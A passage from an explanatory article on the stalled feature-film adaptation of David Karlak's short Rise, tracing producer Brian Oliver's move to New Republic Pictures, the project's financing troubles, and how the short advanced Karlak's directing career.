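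The planned feature seems to have moved with Oliver to New Republic Pictures, the company he set up next. David Karlak's website lists Oliver, at New Republic, and Roy Lee as producers of *Rise*. New Republic officially launched at Cannes in May 2018, with a four-year deal that gave Paramount the first chance to co-finance or distribute its films. Lin's Filmula invested in the fund behind New Republic, so both buyers of *Rise* were still working together.

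Screen Daily's report on the launch names two projects that New Republic and Filmula were making together, *The Creed of Violence*, a thriller set during the Mexican Revolution, and a remake of the 1978 adventure film *The Wild Geese*. It also mentions a heist film, three television series and the 2019 Elton John musical *Rocketman*, but not *Rise*. This doesn't prove that Oliver had dropped *Rise*, since companies don't name every script they own when they launch. But it doesn't seem to have been a priority for him and Lin fourteen months after they had talked of a franchise.

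Money may have been part of the problem. Oliver said at the launch that there had been "a couple starts and stops with potential financing partners". His backers now came from the United States, Europe, India and the Middle East, and Screen Daily's report no longer mentions Hong Kong. Because the film relied on private finance, it could easily have stalled while he looked for new investors, although neither he nor Lin seems to have given this as a reason.

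Karlak's website still describes him as the director of the planned feature, but the text is probably old, because it also places his other studio project, the supernatural action film *Outliers*, at 20th Century Fox, a name that Disney retired in early 2020. *Outliers* had been slow too. Karlak sold it in 2013, and ScreenCrush's critic noted in 2017 that nothing had come of it. Asked about it that spring, Karlak told shots that feature development sometimes "feels like a tree race".

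The short helped Karlak's career more than it helped the feature. Executives at RSA Films, Ridley Scott's commercial production company, called him in for a meeting after seeing *Rise*. They signed him to direct commercials and offered him a virtual reality piece based on Scott's *Alien: Covenant*. The piece came out in April 2017. Karlak told SHOOTonline that as a child he downloaded RSA's commercials over a dial-up connection, and that they seemed to him like "the clipped fingernails of vast cinematic worlds".

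In April 2021 an IMDb reviewer who loved *Rise* asked whether anyone had picked it up as a feature. The producers Lin and Oliver had done so four years earlier. As of December 2026 there is still no sign of a cast, a start of filming or a release date for the feature, or of a formal cancellation.
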